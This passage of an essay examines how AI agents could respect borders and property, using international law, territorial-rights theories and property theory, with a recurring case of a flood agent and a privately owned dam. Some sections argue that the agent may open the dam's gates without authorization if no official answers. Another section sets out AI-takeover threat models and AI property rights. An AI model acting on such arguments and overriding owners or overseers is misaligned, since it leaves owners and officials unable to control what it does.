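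It did so in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had trained, armed and funded the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and had laid mines in Nicaraguan ports. The Court held that an intervention is unlawful if it uses coercion on a matter the state is free to decide, such as its political system or foreign policy. Supporting an armed revolt met this test. The United States had also stopped economic aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 percent and imposed a trade embargo, but the Court did not regard these measures as a breach of the customary rule against intervention. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance.

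The rule therefore only partly protects the fallback in Critch's bargaining argument. It forbids a state from threatening to seize its neighbour's gas field if talks fail, but does much less to restrict a threat to stop buying the neighbour's crops.

A state can violate another's sovereignty without coercing it. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice held that Albania must have known about the mines and was responsible because it gave no warning. A state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's permission, partly to secure evidence. The Court found that this violated Albania's sovereignty,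 even though Albania had wronged Britain.

Other influences cross borders unintentionally. A smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, released sulphur dioxide that drifted south and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In *Trail Smelter*, an arbitration that ended in 1941, the tribunal made Canada pay. It declared that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. On Critch's measure, the smoke would be infiltration, and any amount of infiltration makes the boundary less perfect. The tribunal added a threshold of harm and a standard of proof, and an AI would need both to avoid treating all smoke that drifts across a border as a violation.

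### When a crossing is lawful

A state may consent to a crossing of its border, as when it invites foreign troops, although it can be hard to establish who is entitled to invite them. Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of self-defence against an armed attack, including with help from other states, until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. The Council may also authorize force, as it did in 1990 to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Some governments would also allow force to stop mass atrocities, but most states have not accepted this as a general exception.

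A state that faces a disaster may plead necessity to excuse an otherwise unlawful act. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the affected state. A state that contributed to the emergency cannot use the plea, and no emergency excuses aggression. A state whose plea succeeds may still owe compensation.

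Hungary pleaded necessity before the International Court of Justice in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997). A 1977 treaty required Hungary and Czechoslovakia to build a joint system of locks and dams on the Danube. Hungary suspended its work in 1989 and later abandoned part of the project, arguing that it threatened Budapest's drinking water and the wetlands along the river. The Court accepted that protecting the environment could be an essential interest, and that even a distant danger could count as imminent if it was certain enough. But the plea failed because the dangers were still uncertain in 1989, Hungary had other ways to deal with them, and it had helped to bring the situation about. The Court added that a state is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions for necessity. Czechoslovakia had responded by diverting most of the Danube into a canal on its own territory, which the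 Court also found unlawful.

### Whether states keep to the rules

An AI could follow these rules even if no government did. But the view is meant to give AI boundaries that people have actually agreed on, so it matters whether states follow the law on borders.

The political scientist Mark Zacher (2001), in *The Territorial Integrity Norm*, argued that states mostly respect one another's borders. By his count, about 80 percent of territorial wars from 1648 to 1945 ended in a transfer of territory, against about 30 percent of those after 1945. He found no case since 1976 of a state successfully expanding its territory by force. He attributed the change to both self-interest and new beliefs about what is right.

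Dan Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945 and the Limits of the Territorial Integrity Norm*, challenged this with more comprehensive data. Attempts to conquer whole countries had become rare, but attempts to take parts of countries remained far more common than earlier studies had recognized. Before 1945, a state that wanted land often began a war and then occupied a large area. Later it was more likely to seize a small place, often one with no garrison or inhabitants, and hope that the owner would not fight for it. Some of the disagreement comes from what each of them counted, since a list of wars leaves out land taken without a war.

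If Altman is right, an AI's refusal would matter most when the seizure is small. Governments may not contest the loss of a few square kilometres of empty hillside, but Article 2(4) has no exception for small areas.

Several governments have since put the rules under heavier strain. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and declared four Ukrainian regions annexed that September. It vetoed the Security Council's response, but 141 states in the General Assembly voted to demand its withdrawal and 143 voted to reject the annexations. Many of those states imposed sanctions on Russia or sent Ukraine weapons. In February 2025, a resolution reaffirming Ukraine's territorial integrity got only 93 votes, and the United States voted against it alongside Russia.

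After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Israel invaded Gaza. The International Court of Justice advised in July 2024 that Israel's continued presence in the occupied Palestinian territory was unlawful, and 124 states then demanded that it end within a year. Azerbaijan retook Nagorno-Karabakh in September 2023, and more than 100,000 Armenians fled. The norm of territorial integrity did not protect them, because other states recognized the land as Azerbaijan's. Rwandan-backed rebels captured the Congolese city of Goma in January 2025, and the Security Council unanimously called on Rwanda to withdraw its troops.

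The United States joined Israel's bombing of Iran in June 2025, and the two countries began a larger attack in late February 2026. In January 2026, American forces raided Caracas and took Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, to New York for trial. Brazil and Mexico condemned the raid, while Argentina's president welcomed it. The United States could have vetoed any Security Council resolution condemning it. That same month, President Trump pressed Denmark to give up Greenland and threatened tariffs on European countries that opposed him, then dropped the threat. A state is plainly entitled to decide whether to keep its territory, so the open question under *Nicaragua* would be whether tariffs amount to coercion.

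Few of these governments claimed a right to conquer. Most appealed to self-defence, to a threat across the border or, in Maduro's case, to law enforcement. In *Nicaragua*, the Court reasoned that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by invoking an exception to it. That is fair for a single case, but governments could keep endorsing a rule while its exceptions grew to cover almost anything.

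An AI that must follow such a rule needs a way to interpret breaches of it. Customary law depends on the conduct of states, so a long run of breaches that other states accept might eventually change it. The ban on aggression is harder to change, because lawyers generally class it as a peremptory norm, which only a new norm of the same rank can replace. On that reading, the AI should keep treating Melitopol, a city Russia has occupied since March 2022, as part of Ukraine, though it would still have to deal with whoever runs the city's waterworks.

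Another approach is for the agent to predict what a court would decide. Scholars at O'Keefe and colleagues' workshop discussed this idea for law-following AI in general. It suits domestic law better than international law, because the International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. If an agent expected no judgment and took this as permission, it would conclude that most invasions are allowed.

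Kolt raises two concerns that make the choice of interpretation matter more. Developers are likely to build many agents on a handful of models, so the agents would tend to share the same reading of the law and the same mistakes. If they all treated each breach as loosening the rule, they might weaken it faster than governments would alone. AI systems are also starting to help write law, as when a Brazilian city used one to draft legislation in 2023. A ministry could ask an agent for an opinion on whether a planned raid counts as self-defence, then later give the same agent orders for the raid with that opinion attached.

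Following the rule may also put a state at a disadvantage. If its agents refuse to help take land and its rival's agents would help, its ministers have a reason to delete the rule. The disadvantage is limited, though, because the rule still lets agents help defend their own state and other states that ask for help against an attack.

### The dam

The law gives the city's agent more guidance than a plain rule against crossing boundaries without consent. Entering the dam's control system for an unapproved purpose is probably a crime where the dam stands. Because the city is a public body, international law would attribute the agent's act to the city's country. Opening the gates would not be an attempt to coerce a government, so it probably would not be unlawful intervention. It might still violate sovereignty, as the British minesweeping did, although states disagree about whether sending a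 command over a network counts in the same way as sending a ship.

Nobody with authority over the dam has consented. A failing dam is not an armed attack, and the Security Council will not meet in time. The remaining defence is necessity, and the city has a much better case than Hungary had because the danger is to people's lives and is hours away. It would be harder to show that the act is the only way to protect them. If the city can get everybody out in time, the plea fails, even if the evacuation is miserable and expensive. The harm upstream also has to be limited, so flooding crops in empty fields would probably be allowed, but flooding a village would not. The city might also lose the plea if it had let its own flood walls decay. The agent would not have to decide who owns the valley, but the plea would have to succeed against whichever state does.

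If the agent could excuse itself from the law whenever its own flood forecast looked bad enough, the law would hardly bind it, and even a state is not the sole judge of whether necessity excuses its acts. So the agent should give its evidence to the national officials who answer for the city's acts abroad, keep warning the company and both upstream governments, and leave the gates shut unless an official orders otherwise. In the narrow case where the conditions for necessity hold, the official could give that order without putting the country in breach of international law, though the country might owe the farmers and the company compensation. The upstream state might owe damages for a collapse if it knew the dam was failing and gave no warning.

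If no official responds in time either, this view has no settled answer. Under international law, an act excused by necessity does not wrong the other state, so international law alone would not require the agent to refuse. But the agent could still be committing a crime under the law of the place where the dam stands, and nobody has authorized a city's flood-control system to plead necessity for a whole country.

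## The view that a border must be justified: theories of territorial rights

A map shows which state governs a place but gives no reason why that state should. Existing law mostly takes the matter for granted too. The Montevideo Convention of 1933 defines states as territorial entities and leaves open how a state comes to deserve its territory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Territorial Rights and Territorial Justice* points out. (Its author, Margaret Moore, has a theory of her own, which comes up below.)

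It is fairly easy to argue that people need some government, and that it must cover an area so that neighbours live under the same law. It is much harder to show that a particular government should rule a particular valley, a problem philosophers call the particularity question. An answer has to connect a people, a piece of land and a set of institutions, and theorists disagree about which comes first.

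Theories of territorial rights try to justify a bundle of rights. Jurisdiction is the central one, and states usually also claim control over natural resources, control over who and what crosses the border, and a right of defence. A government can hold some of these rights without the others. Canada's provinces, for example, make their own laws on education and natural resources but run no border controls against each other. An argument that justifies a state's courts may therefore not justify its claim to the oil in its territory.

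### Six answers

In the Lockean theory, a state's territory is the land its members bring with them when they join. John Locke argued in 1689 that people can own land before any state exists, that they set up a government to protect what they own, and that by joining they put their land under its authority. The territory could therefore have holes, since a farmer in the middle of the country might refuse to join or might sell to a foreigner. A. John Simmons, the leading Lockean on territory, replies that people who join a state consent to whatever a peaceful and stable society needs, including a rule that later owners of their land inherit their obligations. Another Lockean, Hillel Steiner, accepts the holes. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Boundaries of Authority*, a review of Simmons's book of that name, Simmons requires actual consent, so no government may rule a minority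 against its will. He would also let states close their airspace and waters only as far as essential functions such as defence require.

In *Lockeans versus Nationalists on Territorial Rights*, David Miller argues that a nation has a claim to jurisdiction over land because it needs control to keep what it has made there. Over generations, a nation irrigates fields, builds towns, buries its dead and attaches meaning to particular places, and the land shapes its culture. By a nation, he means people with a common public culture, such as a shared story about their past and a rough agreement on what the state should spend money on. They may disagree about religion and other matters. The argument also covers indigenous peoples and other small groups with the right kind of tie to a place.

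Functionalists justify a state's territorial rights by what the state does. They draw on Immanuel Kant, who argued that anyone who takes a field for himself restricts everybody else's freedom, and that only a common authority, not his own word, can oblige them to accept his claim. Kant concluded that people who can't avoid living side by side must form a state, and may force each other to do so. In Allen Buchanan's version, the main purpose of political power is to achieve justice, which involves human rights, due process and the rule of law, and a state that provides these has a right to govern. The theory explains why there should be states better than it explains where one should stop and the next begin.

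Anna Stilz combines three values in *Territorial sovereignty*: occupancy, basic justice and collective self-determination. Occupancy is a person's right to live where their plans are rooted, for example through their work and friends, provided that they didn't get there by displacing somebody else. Moore gives groups an occupancy right too. On her account, a state holds territory as the means by which a people living there legitimately governs itself. A people, for her, is a political group rather than a cultural one. It can have a right to its territory even if its government falls short of basic justice and so rules illegitimately.

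Lea Ypi (2014), in *A Permissive Theory of Territorial Rights*, thinks all states hold their land only provisionally. She imagines an environmental group whose members have sworn never to fly but who take a plane to a meeting that could cut air travel and that they can reach no other way. Their flight is permissible only because of its purpose, and only until another way exists. Similarly, a state that takes land obliges everyone else, including people not yet born, to keep out, and it does so without asking them. It may do this only if its citizens are politically committed to creating a global authority that could settle such claims on fair terms. Ypi can accept almost any account of how a people came to occupy its land, since no such account makes its claim final.

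### Three test cases

The table gives the answer each theory most naturally leads to in three cases. In the first, a well-governed state takes over a well-governed neighbour without hurting anyone, and everybody in the neighbour becomes a full citizen of the larger state. In the second, a government collapses and leaves no courts, police or army. In the third, settlers drove a people off its land long ago, and the settlers' descendants now far outnumber those of the people they displaced.

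| Theory | Peaceful annexation | Collapsed state | Settlers in the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockean | Wrong, because the new subjects never consented | Landowners keep their land and may form a new state | The displaced people's heirs still own the land |
| Nationalist | Wrong, because the nation loses control of land it shaped | The nation keeps its claim | Both peoples now have claims |
| Functionalist | Allowed, unless the theory adds a ban on usurpation | Nobody has jurisdiction until somebody restores justice | The settlers' state may govern if it is just |
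| Occupancy | Wrong, because it overrides institutions that people built together | Residents may stay and build a new state | Descendants of both groups may have rights to live there |
| Self-determination | Wrong, because it ends a people's self-government | The people keeps its claim, and outsiders should help | Both groups may have claims, so they may have to share power |
| Permissive | Wrong, because it is a new taking without agreement | Outsiders may visit but not settle without a fair agreement | The settlers' descendants may stay until a global authority decides |

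The standard objection to functionalism is that it seems to permit annexation. If a state earns territory by doing justice, a state that annexes its neighbour seems to earn the land as soon as it governs there justly. Functionalists usually answer that a state must not have usurped its territory. Ypi calls this circular, because taking land is usurpation only if the previous government had a right to it, and that right is what the theory was supposed to explain. A functionalist could say that the neighbour earned its right by governing justly first, but the theory would then need to explain why being first matters as well as being just.

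The problem is also historical. If only states that respect human rights have territorial rights, and Morocco's rulers did not respect human rights, then France violated no territorial right by colonizing Morocco. French rule might have been wrong because it was unjust, but by that standard the rule it replaced was wrong too.

Kant condemned annexation. He compared a state to a tree with its own roots, which nobody may graft onto another. Miller, in *Neo-Kantian Theories of Self-Determination*, asks what these roots could be and points out that Kant thought of peoples as nations with distinct characters. If the roots are national character, functionalism answers the annexation objection by borrowing from nationalism. Stilz first answered that the citizens of a country such as Canada have worked out their laws together over time, and that a forced merger with the United States would override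 that shared work. She later added that a government needs the willing support of a wide majority of those it rules. That requirement explains why annexation is wrong, but it also gives regions such as Quebec a case for leaving a state that treats them well.

The other theories condemn the annexation more easily, but Simmons's theory also condemns almost every existing state, since few if any acquired their land and their subjects' consent cleanly. He can therefore hardly say that the neighbour's government had a good title to lose, and he accepts this. A nationalist has more trouble if the two states share one nation, but might reply that decades of separate government tend to produce separate public cultures. Ypi's difficulty is that her answer depends on when an annexation happened. Following Kant, she forbids new annexations but lets old ones stand for now, partly because the public at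 the time considered them legitimate. Her theory protects even a state whose citizens want nothing to do with a global authority from its neighbours, because any state, however flawed, has already brought some people under common rules, and destroying it would throw them back into lawlessness.

When a state collapses, it matters who held the territorial right in the first place. Catala (2017) explains in *Territorial rights* that, for some theorists, the state only exercises rights on behalf of a group that has long lived there, so the group's claim can outlive its government. Functionalists have no such group to appeal to, so any outsider who restored the courts would seem to gain the right to the territory. Jeremy Waldron, another Kantian, thinks an empire could settle people's disputes perfectly well but would not respect the fact that they may have their own view of how to settle them.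 Miller doubts that people who share only a location have a common view to respect.

The Lockean answer is less secure than it looks. In his earlier work, Simmons held that people naturally own land only while they use it. Refugees from a collapsed country who left their fields idle could then lose them to foreigners who came to farm them, because the foreigners never joined the contract that made paper titles binding. Miller says that the British wartime slogan "Dig for Britain" would then be advice on how to avoid losing the country. Simmons now holds that owners keep land unless they deliberately abandon it. Miller replies that this may be only a convention, like reserving a sun lounger with a towel.

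Stilz and Moore face a different problem. Both think territorial rights depend on a people's ability to govern, which it may have lost because of what others did to it. Moore answers that outsiders have duties to help and not to interfere, but she admits in her encyclopedia entry that critics could call this ad hoc.

The settler case is the most common in real history. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *A Political Theory of Territory* recounts that James I of England chartered the London Company in 1606 to settle North America and claim land for the Crown. Simmons thinks such colonization wronged indigenous peoples by ruling them without consent and by seizing land they owned collectively. On his view, time doesn't cancel the second wrong, because heirs inherit the title. This implies that many millions of people who did nothing wrong are living on somebody else's land. Although his theory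 rests on history, Simmons concedes that the history of land is too tangled to settle actual disputes. He also suggests that making existing states more equal may have to come before redress for past subjection.

Miller's answer favours the settlers more. Nobody thinks England still belongs to the Anglo-Saxons whom the Normans dispossessed, since the two peoples merged long ago. Where the displaced group remains distinct, the settlers' descendants have the same kind of claim as that group, because they too have farmed the land and built on it. It seems to follow that a nation can gain a claim to stolen land by keeping it long enough. Miller says the descendants are innocent, though they may owe compensation, and that legal systems since Rome have let long possession become ownership. He takes this as evidence of a moral consensus, while Simmons regards it as administrative convenience.

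On the occupancy theory, the first settlers on taken land had no right to be there, but their grandchildren displaced nobody and have built their lives there. Stilz's example of wrongful removal is the Navajo. Her critics ask which place each Navajo may return to, since individuals' plans differ. Moore avoids this problem by giving the group a right as well. She distinguishes the loss of property from the loss of occupancy and, according to *Moore's Political Theory of Territory* (2016), thinks each calls for its own kind of restitution, apology and compensation. On Ypi's view, displaced people must wait for an authority that does not exist. Moore objects that universal agreement on territory is so unlikely that calling territorial rights "provisional" comes to mean accepting whatever states there are. Ypi would say that existing borders stay open to criticism in the meantime, and that philosophers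 shouldn't dictate the form of the institution that finally judges them.

### What an AI would have to know

To apply the Lockean theory, an AI would need the history of each plot, including who first worked it, who sold it freely and who agreed to which government. However intelligent it was, it could not recover records that nobody kept. The nationalist theory requires a judgement about which groups are nations, and Miller himself asks whether the Kurds are a nation or an ethnic group spread across four nations. The AI would then have to weigh one people's burial ground against another's irrigation canals. Stilz's theory requires knowing which places millions of people have built their plans around and whether they willingly support their government, which an AI could hardly find out in detail without a great deal of surveillance. Moore's theory requires a history of who displaced whom.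 Few electorates show much sign of wanting a global authority, so either most states fail Ypi's condition or the commitment it requires can be very weak.

Functionalism relies on the facts that are easiest to collect, such as whether courts are fair and police obey the law. It may also be the most dangerous theory to give to a capable AI. If a government's AI could run a neighbouring country's courts and hospitals better than the neighbour does, the government could use functionalism to argue for taking them over. Only the theory's ban on usurpation would rule this out, and Ypi thinks functionalists cannot justify that ban.

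None of these theories can be applied directly to a live dispute. Miller says that all of them, including his own, need a second theory about which compromises are acceptable when past injustice has put the ideal out of reach. Moore concedes that her principle can identify only the heartlands of groups, and that something else, such as consent or convention, must fix the line between them. Even if an AI picked the right theory, it would still need recognized borders for many of the lines it had to follow.

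Some of these philosophers also have reasons to distrust anybody who redraws a border on their own judgement. For Ypi, that would be another unilateral act like those that made every state's claim provisional. Buchanan accepts that some unjustly treated groups may have a moral right to break away, but he is reluctant to write that right into international law because there is no agreed standard for judging such claims. An AI developer would have the same problem, since rival governments would suspect it of choosing a standard that suited its own government. In her book's *Conclusion*, Stilz wants states to reform the system by binding themselves, and she rejects a world government with executive powers. An AI that corrected borders by force would come close to being such a government, even if it had good reasons.

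Simmons has less reason to defer to recognized borders, because he thinks they enclose people no government may rightfully rule. But an AI can refrain from moving a border without treating it as just. It could tell a user that a displaced people has the better claim to some land and still refuse to help seize it.

### The dam

The agent running the city's flood defences cannot work out which state deserves the valley before the dam fails. On most of these theories it doesn't need to, because opening the gates would not annex the valley or drive its people out for good. The farmers have the clearest stake, because they work the fields and their lives are rooted there, whichever government turns out to be theirs. The agent should therefore phone them as well as the ministries. They can't authorize it to operate the dam, but they can agree to the flooding of their own crops and make sure nobody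 is in the way.

Cara Nine and Paulina Ochoa Espejo's theory fits this case better than the other six. They base territory on places whose inhabitants depend on each other, and their main example is a river. On this model, the city and the valley belong together for some purposes, and people upstream have duties to those downstream even across a border. Moore objects that several peoples along a river can share it by treaty without becoming one jurisdiction. On either view, the river's inhabitants should have settled in advance who may open the gates.

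An older idea also supports the city. In the seventeenth century, Hugo Grotius held that the earth was originally common to everybody and that people in desperate need keep a right to use what others have since made their own. People about to drown are plainly in need, though they need the dam rather than the valley.

A nationalist or a defender of self-determination might still object that a people should decide for itself whose land floods. That objection is serious if the city regularly makes that decision for the valley. It is much weaker if this happens once, the decision must be made within a few hours, nobody in the valley is able to make it, and the fields are empty. On this view, the agent may open the gates as far as it must, hand back control as soon as somebody answers, and leave the city to compensate the farmers. The disputed border gives it little reason to hold back, so the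 main remaining obstacle is that a company owns the dam.

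## Theories of property: what makes a holding off limits

Private property lets owners keep out even people who need a thing more than they do, as Jeremy Waldron and James Penner note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004). Philosophers disagree about why anyone should respect such a system, and the answer matters to an AI because it affects which holdings are off limits and when exceptions apply.

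John Locke argued that people own their bodies and therefore their labour, so somebody who clears and plants an unowned field mixes that labour with the land and comes to own it. He added a condition, now called the proviso, that enough land of equal quality must remain for others. The proviso is hard to meet once land is scarce. It is also unclear how much a person comes to own by mixing labour with something. Robert Nozick asked whether somebody who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or has just wasted the juice.

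Nozick's entitlement theory, from 1974, makes a holding just if the holder acquired it fairly from nature or received it voluntarily from somebody entitled to it, with a further principle for correcting past injustice. The result doesn't have to be equal. If a million fans each pay 25 cents to watch a basketball player, he is entitled to the 250,000 dollars. Nozick reads Locke's proviso loosely, so a first taking is fair as long as it leaves nobody worse off than if the thing had stayed open to all. This condition still applies after the taking, so if every water hole in a desert dries up except one, its owner may not charge whatever he likes. Even Nozick, who gives owners stronger rights than most philosophers do, therefore lets a disaster limit them.

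David Hume thought property was a convention. Goods are scarce and people are only moderately generous, so each person leaves others' things alone on the understanding that they will do the same. This requires no promise, just as two people can row a boat in time without having agreed to. Waldron and Penner (2026), in *Notes to Property and Ownership*, mention that philosophers often use this account as their model of conventions in general. The account suits an AI well, because an AI can learn the present convention from fences, registers and habits. But the AI would have to follow any convention that people had settled into, and for much of history that included owning other people.

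Kant connected property to freedom. People could hardly make plans if they could count only on what was in their hands, so others must ask before using someone's things, even when the owner is away. The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein gives the example of a stranger who slips into an empty house, naps in the owner's bed and leaves without a trace. The stranger does no harm but still uses another person's things for his own purposes. An AI that ran its own jobs on a stranger's idle server overnight would do the same kind of wrong. Waldron (1990) contrasts arguments from freedom with arguments from historical entitlement. The difference matters most to people who own nothing. If property is justified because nobody can be free without it, a system that leaves many people with none fails at its purpose.

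The economist Harold Demsetz argued in 1967 that property appears once its benefits outweigh the burden of maintaining it. His example was the Innu of Labrador, whom he called the Montagnais. While they hunted for their own food and clothing, one hunter's catch did little harm to the others. The European fur trade made beavers more valuable and overhunting more harmful, and families came to hold separate hunting territories. Even then, a starving hunter could kill and eat another family's beaver if he left the fur and the tail.

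By 1998, according to Munzer's *Property*, few thinkers still held that first possession alone creates ownership, while arguments from efficiency and from personal development still had supporters, and some philosophers combined several theories. An AI rarely has to choose between these theories, because in a country with working courts most of them support relying on the land register, though for different reasons. They disagree about when to make exceptions.

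### What a stranger has to know

The American lawyer Wesley Hohfeld showed in 1913 that the word "right" covers several relations between people. The company that owns the dam has a claim that strangers keep off it, a privilege to open the gates, a power to let somebody else operate them, and an immunity, so nobody else can sell the dam. Later lawyers thought of property as a bundle of such rights, which the law can divide up in any way. The farmers may hold a right to irrigation water, a bank may hold a mortgage, and a regulator may have the power to inspect.

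This picture is accurate, but a stranger would need to know a great deal to act on it. Merrill and Smith (2001), in *What Happened to Property in Law and Economics?*, object that it leaves out what makes property distinctive, which is that it binds an indefinite number of people who have never dealt with the owner. In Penner's example, a pedestrian walking through a car park knows not to take any of the cars, even without knowing who owns them, whether the owners are rich, or which cars belong to a leasing company.

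Like a passer-by, an AI agent may know nothing about an owner's plans, debts or attachments, but it can usually find out fairly easily that a thing doesn't belong to its principal and that nobody has given permission. Merrill and Smith's *The Property/Contract Interface* explains the difference between property and contract by how much information people have to process. Two companies can make their contract as complicated as they like because it is mainly they who have to understand it, whereas a property line has to be simple enough for millions of strangers to respect.

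*Property as the Law of Things* (Smith 2012) argues that people's interest is in using things, and that keeping others out is only a means of protecting whatever use the owner chooses. Exclusion can therefore have exceptions where it stops serving use. An old maxim gave landowners unlimited rights to the air above their land, and Merrill and Smith cite it as a rule that involves no weighing of costs and benefits. In 1946 the United States Supreme Court declined to apply the maxim to airliners, because every long flight would have trespassed on countless owners' property.

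AI might weaken the case for simple rules. In *Making Coasean Property More Coasean*, Merrill and Smith argue that if bargaining and information cost nothing, the form of property would not affect efficiency. An agent that could read every lease and contact every owner in a second would come closer to that condition than any human stranger. But it would also have less excuse for crossing without asking the owner.

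### Asking or paying

Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972) separates two decisions that the law has to make. In an example from *Who Owns What?*, lawmakers first decide whether a resident is entitled to clean air or a polluter is entitled to pollute. They then decide how to protect that entitlement. Under an agreement rule, which lawyers call a property rule, nobody may take the entitlement unless its holder accepts a price. Under a payment rule, or liability rule, others may take it without asking if they pay the value a court sets. The law also forbids the sale of some things, such as a person's freedom.

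Suppose an AI agent schedules deliveries for a builder. Driving across a farmer's field would save the builder 100 and do 60 of damage to the grass. Under a payment rule, the trucks cross, the builder pays 60 and keeps 40, and the farmer breaks even. Under an agreement rule, any price between 60 and 100 suits both sides, so the trucks probably still cross, but the farmer gets part of the 40. If nobody can reach the farmer to agree on a price, the trucks stay out and the 40 is lost.

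Suppose the farmer has planted a seed trial in one corner and the crossing would cost him 140. The agent sees only grass, so under the payment rule it sends the trucks and the builder pays 60. The builder gains 40, the farmer loses 80, and together they are 40 worse off. A court might raise the damages later, but only if the farmer could prove what the trial was worth. Under the agreement rule, he turns down every offer up to 100, the most the builder would pay, and doesn't have to explain why.

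Let p be the chance that an owner has a hidden loss of this size, and q the chance that the agent can reach an owner and close a deal in time when one is possible. The average gain to both sides together is then

$$\text{payment rule: } 40 - 80p \qquad\qquad \text{agreement rule: } 40\,q\,(1-p)$$

If one owner in five has a hidden loss, the payment rule yields 24 and the agreement rule yields 32q, so asking is better when the agent can close more than three quarters of the possible deals. This matches the standard lesson in Truth on the Market's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, which concludes from the article that agreement rules fit where value is hard to establish and bargaining is easy. If the agent can't reach any owners, q is zero and crossing is better as long as p is below one half.

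That calculation overrates the payment rule because it treats the agent's mistakes as random. An agent that compares thousands of fields and picks the cheapest to cross tends to pick those whose value it has underestimated. Its principal also gains from low estimates. Smith (2004) defends agreement rules partly on these grounds. Agreement rules leave valuation to owners, who know most about it, while people can manipulate the prices that payment rules rely on.

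### Storms

Two American cases show how courts move from one rule to the other in an emergency. In November 1904 a storm caught Sylvester Ploof, his wife and their two children in a sloop on Lake Champlain, and they tied up at a dock on Henry Putnam's island. Putnam's servant cast the boat off, and the storm wrecked it on the shore and injured the family. On an ordinary day Putnam could have turned them away, but in *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908) the Vermont Supreme Court held that necessity could justify using another person's dock, so Ploof could sue Putnam for what the servant did.

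A year after the Ploofs' accident, a storm struck the port of Duluth while the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading. The crew kept the ship tied to the dock, replacing the ropes as they wore through, and the waves threw it against the dock, causing $500 of damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), the Minnesota Supreme Court found that staying was prudent but made the ship's owner pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock's expense. The majority compared the crew to a starving man who may take food to stay alive but should pay for it once he can. Two judges dissented, arguing that anyone who builds a dock and does business with ships accepts the risk of storms.

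Together the cases replace the agreement rule with a payment rule while the danger lasts, and they take away the owner's right to resist. A city's situation is somewhat different. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), the mayor of San Francisco ordered a house blown up to stop a fire, and the California Supreme Court held that he owed the owner nothing, even for goods the owner could have carried out in time. Many people would find the payment rule in *Vincent* fairer, since the whole city benefited and one household bore the loss.

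### AIs that own things

An AI might also have reasons of its own to respect property if it could own some. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models a conflict between humans and capable AIs whose goals differ from theirs. If neither side attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

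A contract not to attack would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it after an attack. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make ordinary contracts, such as one exchanging a vaccine design for computing time. Each trade is worth only 3 to each side, but after 1,667 trades each side's total passes 5,000. An AI would gain little from trading if anybody could take its earnings, so it would also need the rights to own property and to sue anyone who damages it, which companies already have.

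The result depends on how much less the two sides value later gains than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein leave out this discounting and think that including it would generally just require more trades. But if each trade counts for at least 0.06 percent less than the one before, the total never exceeds 5,000, however many trades follow. At one trade a day, the scheme works only if the two sides discount the future by less than about 20 percent a year, a figure that must also cover any chance that trade breaks down.

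For peace to last, humans must also continue to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein, like Duettmann, Miller and Peterson, think specialization could ensure this. An AI short of chips could gain by paying people to maintain its servers, which would free its chips for better uses. The AI would lose its reason for peace if it were short of energy instead, because people would compete with it for what it needs most, or if it were so powerful that it would lose almost nothing in a war.

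Guive Assadi's argument in *The case for AI property rights* does not assume that AIs will want human labour. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. The other 49 American states could change the Constitution to take Alaska's wealth, roughly a trillion dollars, and would easily win a war over it. Assadi argues that they don't take it mainly because everybody else would wonder who was next, and investment would collapse. He thinks AIs with property would have the same worry about taking from humans, since each generation of AIs can expect a more capable one to follow it.

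In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview from February 2026, Filan objected that AIs could take property only from owners who no longer produce anything. Assadi replied that any AI can expect to become obsolete while it still has savings, so it would not want this to become normal. Even AIs that never feared obsolescence might hold back if weaker AIs they depended on would stop working for them. Filan also pointed out that humans kill pigs without worrying about the precedent. Assadi answered that animals cannot understand an offer and don't follow property rules themselves, whereas a beach ice-cream seller keeps his property alongside Amazon without understanding how Amazon works.

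The objection that seems hardest to answer is Filan's, that once one AI seizes human property, the others have less reason to hold back. Filan imagined that each AI might have a 0.5 percent chance of doing so. With 200 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and suggested that AIs might police one another. He also accepts that property rights would not restrain a single AI that quickly outgrew everybody else. He roughly guesses that the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction is 5 to 10 percent if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

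A reader of the forum post *AI Rights for Human Safety* asked whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything. According to the reply, that depends on whether people keep an advantage in producing some goods. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property regardless of the law, and thinks humans could live on what they still own.

Even if Assadi is right, the fear of being next protects confidence in the system more than it protects each owner. A trespass that nobody discovers doesn't damage confidence. Strong parties have also taken a great deal without causing the property system to collapse. Thomas Jefferson planned to get Native American tribes to give up most of their land through half-forced sales, a plan Assadi describes as economically rational, though not as just.

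### The dam

On an ordinary day the agent should leave the company's gates alone, even if it forecasts floods better than the company does. Most of the theories make an exception for an emergency like this one. Locke, much like Grotius, gave people in extreme want a claim on what others can spare. Hume thought that a shipwreck suspends the rules of property, so survivors may seize whatever will save them. Nozick left open whether rights still hold when respecting them would lead to catastrophe. Kant held that necessity never makes a wrong act right, although he thought a court could not usefully punish someone who acted to save his own life. A Kantian would want an official with authority over the dam to give the order.

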